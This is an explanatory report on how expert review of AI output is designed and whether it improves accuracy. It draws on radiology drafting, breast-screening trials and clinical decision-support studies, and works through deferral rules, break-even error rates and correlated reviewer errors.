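# Expert Review of AI Output: How It Is Designed, Whether It Catches Errors, and Who Answers for the Interpretation

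## What expert review of AI output is and what it is for

Expert review of AI output, also called expert-in-the-loop validation, means that a qualified person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The output may be a diagnosis, a fraud alert, a grade, a draft contract or a score that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a study of how law treats these arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe that regulators often respond to worries about such systems by requiring or encouraging a "human in the loop". They add that the rules seldom state what the human is there to do.

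### A draft and a signature

In radiology, for example, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied the live use of a model that drafts X-ray reports at a twelve-hospital academic health system based in Chicago. When an X-ray is complete, a server sends the model the images, the reason for the examination and an earlier image for comparison. The model drafts a full report, typically in three seconds. The radiologist opens the draft in the usual reporting software, looks at the images, corrects the text and signs. Other clinicians then rely on that report to treat the patient.

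Radiologists read 11,980 X-rays this way between November 2023 and April 2024. Huang and colleagues compared them with an equal number that the same radiologists had read before they first used the model. Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Colleagues of the radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the time saved. In the median chest report, the radiologists changed, added or deleted about 31 words for every 100 the model had written, including both corrections of fact and changes of phrasing.

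Vendors are developing commercial versions. Aidoc's drafting tool received a Breakthrough Device Designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation gives a device a faster path through review but does not permit its sale. A second vendor received the same designation in November. Its announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes the radiologist as "reviewing, editing, and approving every report" and the product as investigational.

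### Three jobs under one word

Reviewing a draft report covers three jobs. One is checking facts, such as whether there is air between the lung and the chest wall, as the draft states. The reviewer can usually settle this from the images.

Another is interpretation, or deciding what the finding means for this patient and what should follow. Air in that space is a pneumothorax, and it can collapse the lung. It may be expected soon after chest surgery, but in someone about to go home from the emergency department it calls for an immediate phone call. Radiology reports already separate findings from interpretation by listing the findings and then giving an impression drawn from them. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a design proposal for reporting software, would keep this separation in AI drafts. The software would draft an impression only from findings that a radiologist has confirmed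 or that link back to evidence, so that nobody mistakes the text for an autonomous diagnosis.

A reviewer can check AI output well and still miss a bad interpretation. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that assumes blood transfusions are available when it estimates the risk of a treatment. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but it makes the estimate misleading for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, even though the calculation is correct. The problem has grown with the technology. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that laboratory analysers and monitors supply data for the clinician to interpret, whereas current AI systems supply the interpretation itself.

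The remaining job is to take interpretive responsibility, which is the duty to decide what an output means, give reasons for that reading, and answer for it if it is wrong. The radiologist's signature records that someone approved the text, but it does not establish who holds that duty. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe human oversight as a control that does not transfer accountability. On their view, a hospital that adds a reviewer still has to answer for the system. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly bear responsibility if that person has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. The legal duties differ by country and profession.

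### Before or after the AI's answer

In an independent reading, the expert judges the case before seeing the AI's answer. In dependent review, the expert sees the AI's answer first, then accepts or changes it. The Chicago workflow is dependent review, and Huang and colleagues liken it to a senior radiologist editing a trainee's report.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a prospective study, compared chest X-ray reports drafted with and without AI. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited an AI draft and another wrote a report unaided. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports. The AI-assisted reports scored higher for quality, averaging 4.36 against 4.12. This is evidence that a draft can help a junior reader, but the study did not test whether the same reader would do better still by forming a view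 before opening the draft.

Sánchez argues for the independent reading because of how it affects clinicians' reliance on AI. Clinicians who form hypotheses first can treat the AI's output as more evidence and investigate any disagreement, while those who start from the output may anchor on it and defer to it when they disagree. He describes these as two ends of a scale and has not measured how many clinicians are at either end.

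In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) draw a related distinction based on whether a person could have reached the same judgment without the system. A radiologist editing a draft could, because the X-ray is on the screen, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. Access to the original evidence allows the reviewer to check the output independently but does not guarantee that they will.

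### Two kinds of error and how to count them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation makes an error of commission, and one who misses something the system did not flag makes an error of omission.

AI drafts can contain false statements and leave out findings. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a test in which radiologists assessed AI-written and radiologist-written reports on the same X-rays. At least one sentence was wrong in 12.3% of the AI reports and 11.0% of the human ones, a gap within the margin of error. The gap was larger for omissions, which appeared in 12.7% of the AI reports and 8.0% of the human ones. A reviewer can see a wrong sentence in the report and question it,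 but has to search the image again to find an omission.

Counting errors requires a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as true when they score the model and the reviewer. Two common measures depend on it. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a workflow finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Huang and colleagues ran an alert system alongside their drafting model to flag patients with an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention, but did not show the alerts to clinicians. The counts below follow from their figures for 97,651 X-rays.

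| | Urgent, unexpected pneumothorax | No such finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 54 |
| No alert | 9 | 97,564 |

Sensitivity was 72.7% (24 out of 33), and specificity was 99.9% (97,564 out of 97,618). But only 24 of the 78 alerts, fewer than a third, concerned the patients the system was meant to find, because such patients are rare.

The 54 unwanted alerts also show that checking a finding is different from interpreting it. In 32 of them, the system was right that the patient had a pneumothorax, but either the radiologist had not called the clinical team about it or the case did not meet the criteria for an urgent alert. In a few cases, the system lacked up-to-date information about where the patient was or what earlier images had shown.

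The reviewer's performance needs separate measures. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer detects. The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. A study like this one cannot provide either rate, because its reference standard was the radiologist's own final report. If the model and the radiologist both missed a pneumothorax, the case counts as a correct decision not to alert. A fair test of the reviewer needs an independent reference standard, such as a panel of other experts or the patient's later course.

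### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in a case and produces a result. A person in the loop approves each output. A person on the loop monitors the system as it runs and can intervene. A person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews totals, such as monthly error counts. Darapaneni and colleagues use all three terms, but "over the loop" is not standard. According to *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), European Union guidance from 2019 instead uses the term "human in command" for the person with ultimate authority over the system.

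Baum and Laux distinguish a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the output goes ahead anyway, the person is a switch and is on the loop. A radiologist whose signature releases each report is a gate. If the hospital changed the software so that normal reports went out after an hour unless someone objected, the same radiologist would be on the loop.

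An organisation can oversee AI from several positions at once. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report works in real time. A designer who watches for declining performance across many cases works at the systemic level, and a compliance officer can order retraining after reports from patients. Baum and Laux see particular value in such layers when the person who approves the outputs is also expected to oversee the system. That person is part of the process under scrutiny, so someone else should watch from outside it.

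None of these positions guarantees a real check. A person who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but Baum and Laux deny that this is oversight. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the loop metaphor itself. They argue that it hides what the person does and makes systems seem safe when they may not be, much as "greenwashing" makes products seem good for the environment when they may not be.

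### Where the worry comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation the person prevents harm, in weapons research they authorise a consequential act, and in machine learning they supply feedback for training. A radiologist's edit could do all three at once if the hospital reused it as training data.

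Doubts about the arrangement go back to human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process control, with examples from aircraft flight decks. Designers automated what they could and left operators to watch the automation and take over when it failed. She argued that people do this task badly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

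Bainbridge's deeper objection is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept. She called making that judgment "an impossible task".

Her argument applies only partly to expert review. A radiologist with a draft is reading and editing rather than monitoring a dial that rarely changes, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly. The log is a closer parallel, because people can sign a page without paying attention to it, just as they can copy a number. Review also becomes more like the monitoring Bainbridge described as drafts improve and serious errors become rarer. Her question about competence applies fully when a model outperforms its reviewer on a task.

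### What people want from the review

People ask for a reviewer for quite different reasons. Crootof and colleagues identify nine, and divide the corrective one into error, context and bias:

- to catch outputs that are wrong
- to add context, by adjusting a generally sound answer to the person or situation at hand
- to correct unfairness, such as face recognition that misidentifies Black women more often than white men
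- to take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down
- to give reasons, which can make a decision more legitimate to those it affects
- to respect the dignity of people who would otherwise be subject to a machine's decision
- to have someone to hold liable
- to show that somebody has done something about the risk
- to slow the process down
- to protect the reviewer's own job
- to help users deal with the system, by entering information or explaining results

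Michigan's unemployment agency shows why expert review is needed to correct errors. Its MIDAS system accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of these accusations wrong, compared with 44% in cases where a human reviewer had taken part. This suggests that review helped, although a process that gets 44% of its fraud findings wrong is still a bad one. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the reviewers added.

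Each purpose needs a different design. A reviewer meant to catch errors must have the power to change the result. A reviewer meant to explain decisions needs insight into how the system reached them, but does not need the power to change them. A reviewer meant to absorb blame only needs to be present. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell customers what the computer will allow. Customers can complain to the clerk, but the clerk cannot correct anything. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same problem when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

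The purposes of a single review design can also conflict. The Chicago hospitals measured their drafting tool partly by the seconds it saved, but someone who wants review to slow decisions down would count some of that saved time as a loss. Some people also defend review to protect their jobs, and Crootof and colleagues note that they often argue that only they can catch the machine's mistakes. That claim may be true, but it needs its own evidence, and if the concern is accuracy, a better model is another possible solution.

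## Dividing cases between the model and the expert

An organisation that wants expert review has to decide which cases reach the expert, what the expert sees, and whose answer stands when the expert and the model disagree. Five arrangements are common, and many organisations combine them.

### The model drafts and the expert edits

The model drafts from the case file, and the expert checks the draft against the original material and approves it, as in the Chicago hospitals. An expert still looks at every case, so the organisation mainly saves writing time.

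Because this is dependent review, the expert's agreement is weaker evidence than a separate opinion would be. The workflow fails when the expert misses an error or omission, which is more likely if the expert receives only the draft. Someone who edits a summary of a long file without opening the file can improve the wording but can't tell if a fact is missing.

### Both judge independently and another expert settles disagreements

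In one procedure, the model and an expert judge the same case independently. If they agree, the organisation uses their answer, and otherwise another expert decides. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this procedure with a majority vote among three people, in which the third person votes only if the first two disagree.

For yes-or-no questions the comparison takes a little algebra. Suppose each person is right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer if the person and the model are both right, or if one of them is wrong and the tiebreaker is right:

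accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

If people are right 80% of the time and the model 90%, the tree is right 92.8% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote of three people. The tree also needs an average of 1.26 people per case, while the vote needs 2.32. But if the model is right only 70% of the time, the tree's accuracy drops to 86.4%, which is worse than the vote. Using the tree therefore requires a model that is at least as accurate as the average individual expert.

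Berger and colleagues then applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human choices than the majority vote and was more accurate in every dataset, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points. But it was less accurate than the model alone in all six. The algebra above assumes independent errors, whereas real people and models tend to make errors on the same cases. Berger and colleagues recommend the tree for settings where law, public trust or the risk of unexpected AI failures requires a person to approve each decision.

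The tree misses cases where the person and the model make the same mistake, because a case is checked again only when they disagree. The tiebreaker can also be wrong. In the re-analysis, the tiebreaking answers came from people who had judged the case without knowing about any disagreement. In practice, the tiebreaker knows about the disagreement and may trust a colleague over the model.

In UK breast screening, two readers, usually radiologists, assess each mammogram, and another expert arbitrates if they disagree. France's Institut national du cancer summarises a retrospective study of 50,000 women from two National Health Service (NHS) centres, in which an AI system replaced one reader. Twenty-two readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. The final decisions were no worse than those of two human readers, within a margin of 5%, and took less work. The arbitrators improved specificity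 by overruling false alarms from the AI, but they also overruled it for some women who were later found to have cancer. Some of the saved work was offset because an AI and a human needed an arbitrator more often than two humans did, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*.

### The model sorts the cases and experts read only some

To save more expert time, an organisation can have the model score every case, send only some of them to an expert, and decide the rest alone. This is called deferral, and it needs a rule for which cases go to the expert.

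The usual rule compares expected losses, where an expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. The organisation should send a case to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the expert's time. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 3, the expert should get the case when the model's chance of error is more than 3 percentage points higher than the expert's.

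| | Loss if the model decides | Loss if the expert decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case: model wrong 4% of the time, expert 2% | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Model |
| Hard case: model wrong 20% of the time, expert 8% | 20 | 8 + 3 = 11 | Expert |

The expert is more accurate on both cases, but on the easy one their accuracy reduces the expected loss by 2 while their time adds 3. With these values, the expert should decide a case only if the model's error rate on it is more than three percentage points above their own. If 800 of 1,000 cases are easy and 200 are hard, the total expected loss is 7,200 when the model decides them all and 6,200 when the expert does. Giving the easy cases to the model and the hard ones to the expert, as the rule requires, lowers it to 5,400.

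How cases should be divided depends heavily on the loss assigned to an error. If that loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the easy case has an expected loss of 40 with the model and 23 with the expert, so the expert should read every case. Someone has to choose this value, because it can't be derived from accuracy data.

To apply the rule, an organisation must know:

- how likely the model is to be wrong on this particular case, which requires confidence scores that match its real error rate
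- how likely the expert is to be wrong on the same kind of case (average accuracy will not do, because the expert will receive the harder ones)
- what each kind of error costs, since a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall do not cost the same
- what the expert's time costs, including delays to other work.

The expert's error rate is hard to measure because it can change with the workflow. Experts may put in less effort when they see a confident answer from the model, or judge differently when they know they no longer get the easy cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) propose a way to handle this without modelling how people think. They measure a single curve, V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing x, the model's calibrated estimate of the probability that the answer is "true".

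The model alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is higher than that, the person should decide, and otherwise the model should. This is the deferral rule when all errors are equally bad and the person's time is ignored. The economists call the curve V a sufficient statistic, meaning that a designer needs no other information about how people behave, because the curve already includes their biases and their loss of effort. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the designer words it or which other cases they receive.

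They tested the method on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a link to a web search on screen. When the model estimated a 57% chance that a statement was true, people were right about 64% of the time, so their judgment improved accuracy. When the estimate was 81%, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by copying the model. The best policy was to give people the statements with estimates between 33% and 69% and automate the others.

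| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest and see the model's estimate | 75.1% |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.8% |
| People decide every case and see the model's estimate | 73.5% |
| Model decides every case | 73.3% |
| People decide every case without the model's estimate | 67.3% |

A second experiment with new participants tested five policies, and each policy's predicted accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of its measured accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well. Showing people the model's estimate on uncertain cases added almost nothing, since an estimate near 50% gives them little information.

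The participants were members of the public, so the cut-offs of 33% and 69% don't show where a hospital should set its own. A hospital would have to measure the curve for its own staff. The cut-offs also change as models improve. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy still sent people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than before. But the policy's estimated accuracy was barely higher than that of the model alone.

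### Sorting in practice: the Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI score determined whether a second radiologist read it as well. This was more cautious than full deferral.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images unaided and then looked again with the suspicious areas marked. The software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists had instructions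 to recall those women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, and readers could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, The Lancet) reports the main results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts of cancers and readings.

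| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis, and their rate was the trial's main outcome. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. So the trial shows that replacing most second readings with AI support did not make interval cancers much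 more common, though it does not establish that they became rarer.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, while the rates in the table correspond to about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Many of the extra cancers found at screening were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which doctors would want to find early. Others might never have caused harm. Follow-up over further screening rounds would help to tell these apart.

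In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a reduction of 44.3%. The reduction for the whole trial was 44.2%. These figures count readings, including those at consensus meetings, rather than hours. If radiologists take longer over a mammogram because nobody else will read it, the percentage of time saved is smaller.

Sorting fails when a dangerous case gets a low score. Lång and colleagues cite earlier retrospective studies that used the same version of the software, in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 but only 45% of interval cancers did. More than half of the cancers that ordinary screening had missed would therefore have gone to a single radiologist, who would also have seen a reassuring score. The trial tested the sorting, visible scores, marks and recall instruction together, so it cannot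 show how much each contributed.

Routine programmes elsewhere report similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while reader workload fell by 33.5%. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the groups of women may explain part of the gap.

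### The expert decides and the model checks the expert

The expert can also decide first, before seeing any advice from the model. The model then compares the decision with the record and alerts the expert only if it finds a possible mistake.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool of this kind called AI Consult, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. When a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends what they have written so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but they can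 still leave their decision unchanged.

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

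These gains required more than installing the software. Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, both for clinicians who had the tool and for a comparison group, for whom it ran silently. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, which means clinicians with the tool were often missing or ignoring its warnings. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached people individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the month before the coaching began, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors had been too small to distinguish from chance.

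In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial at the same network, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. However, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group.

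Several factors may explain why better notes did not lead to measurably better health. One of the researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. A trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths. Clinicians also did not always act on the warnings. A panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

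Judging such a tool from the notes may have a more basic problem. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar arrangement at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

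The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infection. It did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

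This workflow has two weaknesses. The first is that the model can check only what the expert has written down, so if a health worker never asks about a symptom, the plan may fit the notes and still be wrong for the patient. Even when Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved but still closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'. The second is that the person who made the mistake also decides whether to accept the correction. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Many of these cases were harder than the workers would normally treat alone, and a more experienced reviewer might choose better.

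One way around that weakness is to send the warning to somebody else. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the AI score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This catches more of what the radiologists overlook, but unlike MASAI, which reduced the number of readings, it adds meetings.

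### Experts inspect a sample

In the remaining arrangement, people use the model's output right away, and experts later examine some of it to see how well the system is working. The experts can see the input, the output and what people did with the output. Penda did this with an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it. Its quality team randomly selected 100 cases and scored the model's responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Sixty-four received a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little documentation to judge. The team found no unsafe responses.

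That result is reassuring about common errors but much less so about rare ones. With no unsafe responses in 99 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. In the later trial, the panel judged 11 of 1,000 red alerts from the newer version to be clearly unsafe and inappropriate. If the earlier version had produced unsafe responses at that rate, a sample of 99 would have had about a one-in-three chance of containing none. An organisation worried about a rare but serious error needs a much larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more of the cases where such an error is likely.

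Inspecting a sample also doesn't help patients outside it, and the findings may come too late for those in it. Sampling is better suited to finding faults in the workflow. Penda's reviewers noticed that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored feedback that was correct and useful. The company then rebuilt the tool to run automatically.

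## When review improves the result and when it worsens it

A reviewer who can change an AI system's output can both remove errors and introduce them. Review improves the result when the reviewer removes more errors than they introduce, and that depends heavily on how often the model is wrong.

### The break-even error rate

Let p be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. Let c be the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer both catches and correctly fixes. This is stricter than the catch rate, because a reviewer can notice an error and replace it with a different one. Let f be the false override rate. After review, the remaining errors are the wrong outputs that the reviewer did not fix, p(1 − c), and the correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − p)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

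e = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Review helps only if the errors it removes, pc, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − p)f. Rearranging that condition gives the break-even point:

p > f / (c + f)

Suppose a reviewer flags 44% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, and every flagged wrong output is fixed while every flagged correct one is spoiled. Review then reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than 18.5% of the time (0.10 / 0.54). If the model is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors. The reviewer fixes 22 and leaves 28, but also spoils 95 of the 950 correct outputs. That makes 123 errors, or 12.3%, more than twice as many as the model made alone.

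This is an illustration and not a forecast. The two rates come from a test of real reviewers, but a flag is not a change. Someone who flags an output may look again and leave it alone, which would lower f. They may also flag a real error and then fail to fix it, which would lower c. Better reviewers change the answer a great deal:

| Reviewer | Break-even point | Errors after review if the model is wrong 5% of the time | Errors after review if the model is wrong 20% of the time |
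|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes 44%, spoils 10% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 19.2% |
| Fixes 80%, spoils 10% | 11.1% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Fixes 44%, spoils 2% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| Fixes 80%, spoils 2% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 5.6% |

When a model is accurate, leaving its correct outputs alone matters more than catching its errors. A model that is wrong 5% of the time produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so cutting the false override rate by one percentage point prevents as many errors as raising c, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, by 19 points. A reviewer who fixed every error but spoiled 10% of the correct outputs would raise the error rate from 5% to 9.5%.

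The formula counts all errors equally, but their costs often differ, as in the deferral rule. If each model error costs ten times as much as each error the reviewer introduces, the first reviewer in the table cuts the total cost for the 5% model from 500 units per 1,000 outputs to 375, even though the number of errors more than doubles. An organisation that defends review on these grounds needs to know which errors its reviewers introduce and what those errors cost.

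### Why rare errors are harder to find

The calculation above holds c and f fixed as the model improves, but in practice both are likely to change. Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains why.

In this account, the reviewer finds each output suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer sets a threshold of suspicion and changes any output above it. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs.

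The best threshold for overriding an output depends on how common errors are. If half of all outputs are wrong, moderate suspicion is a good reason to change one. If one in twenty is wrong, most outputs that look moderately suspicious are correct, because correct outputs are so much more common. The table below follows one reviewer with a fixed ability to tell right from wrong, enough to catch 44% of errors while overriding 10% of correct outputs. It assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones, that the reviewer fixes every error they catch, and that they choose the threshold that leaves the fewest errors.

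| Model's error rate | Share of errors caught | False override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 29% | 28.6% |
| 20% | 25% | 3.7% | 17.8% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Given what they can see, this reviewer does best by accepting almost every output from the most accurate model, even though this lets through 98% of the errors. If missing an error is ten times as bad as spoiling a correct output, the best threshold for overriding is lower, and the reviewer should catch about 50% of the errors while overriding 13% of the correct outputs.

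A reviewer who expects a draft to be right may also search it less thoroughly or stop sooner, as Bainbridge's operators stopped monitoring systems that had long worked acceptably. The reviewer then has weaker evidence and becomes worse at telling right from wrong at any threshold. For both reasons, an organisation can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors when errors are rare as they did in a test full of planted errors or with last year's model.

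### Why a second check adds less than expected

An obvious remedy is to add another reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But reviewers with similar training tend to find the same errors difficult. If each misses a share q and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is:

q² + r × q(1 − q)

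If each reviewer misses 20% of errors (q) and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%, of errors. The second reviewer still helps, but three times as many errors remain as the 4% expected if the misses were independent. The second reviewer misses 60% of the errors that the first one misses.

The second reviewer can also spoil correct outputs. Suppose either reviewer may change an output, and each spoils 10% of the correct ones, again with a correlation of 0.5. Together they spoil 14.5%. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the error rate after review is 10.5% with one such reviewer and 14.4% with two. Requiring both to agree before changing anything would avoid much of this damage, but they would catch fewer errors.

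The same problem arises between the reviewer and the model. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a mathematical analysis, uses the correlation between a person's errors and a model's to measure shared blind spots. This correlation can have a large effect. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI tool diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly, and considers how often the doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones.

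For a yes-or-no diagnosis, whether review improves the result depends largely on the correlation between the doctors' errors and the tool's. If the errors are independent, the doctors judging alone would be right on 80% of the cases that the tool gets wrong. If the correlation is 0.5, they would be right on only 20%. The doctors and the tool would then disagree on 14% of patients, and the tool would be right in six of every seven disagreements. A doctor who overruled the tool at every disagreement would bring the hospital's accuracy back to 80%.

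### Two tests of success

Whether review improves the result also depends on the baseline. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that oversight may count as successful if the human and AI together perform better than the AI alone or at least as well as the unaided human. A workflow can meet only one of these criteria.

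Suppose the reviewer who fixes 44% of errors and spoils 10% of correct outputs is wrong 20% of the time when working unaided.

| | Model wrong 15% of the time | Model wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, model alone | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Errors, model plus reviewer | 16.9% | 23.8% |
| Errors, expert unaided | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Does the pair beat the model alone? | No | Yes |
| Does the pair at least match the unaided expert? | Yes | No |

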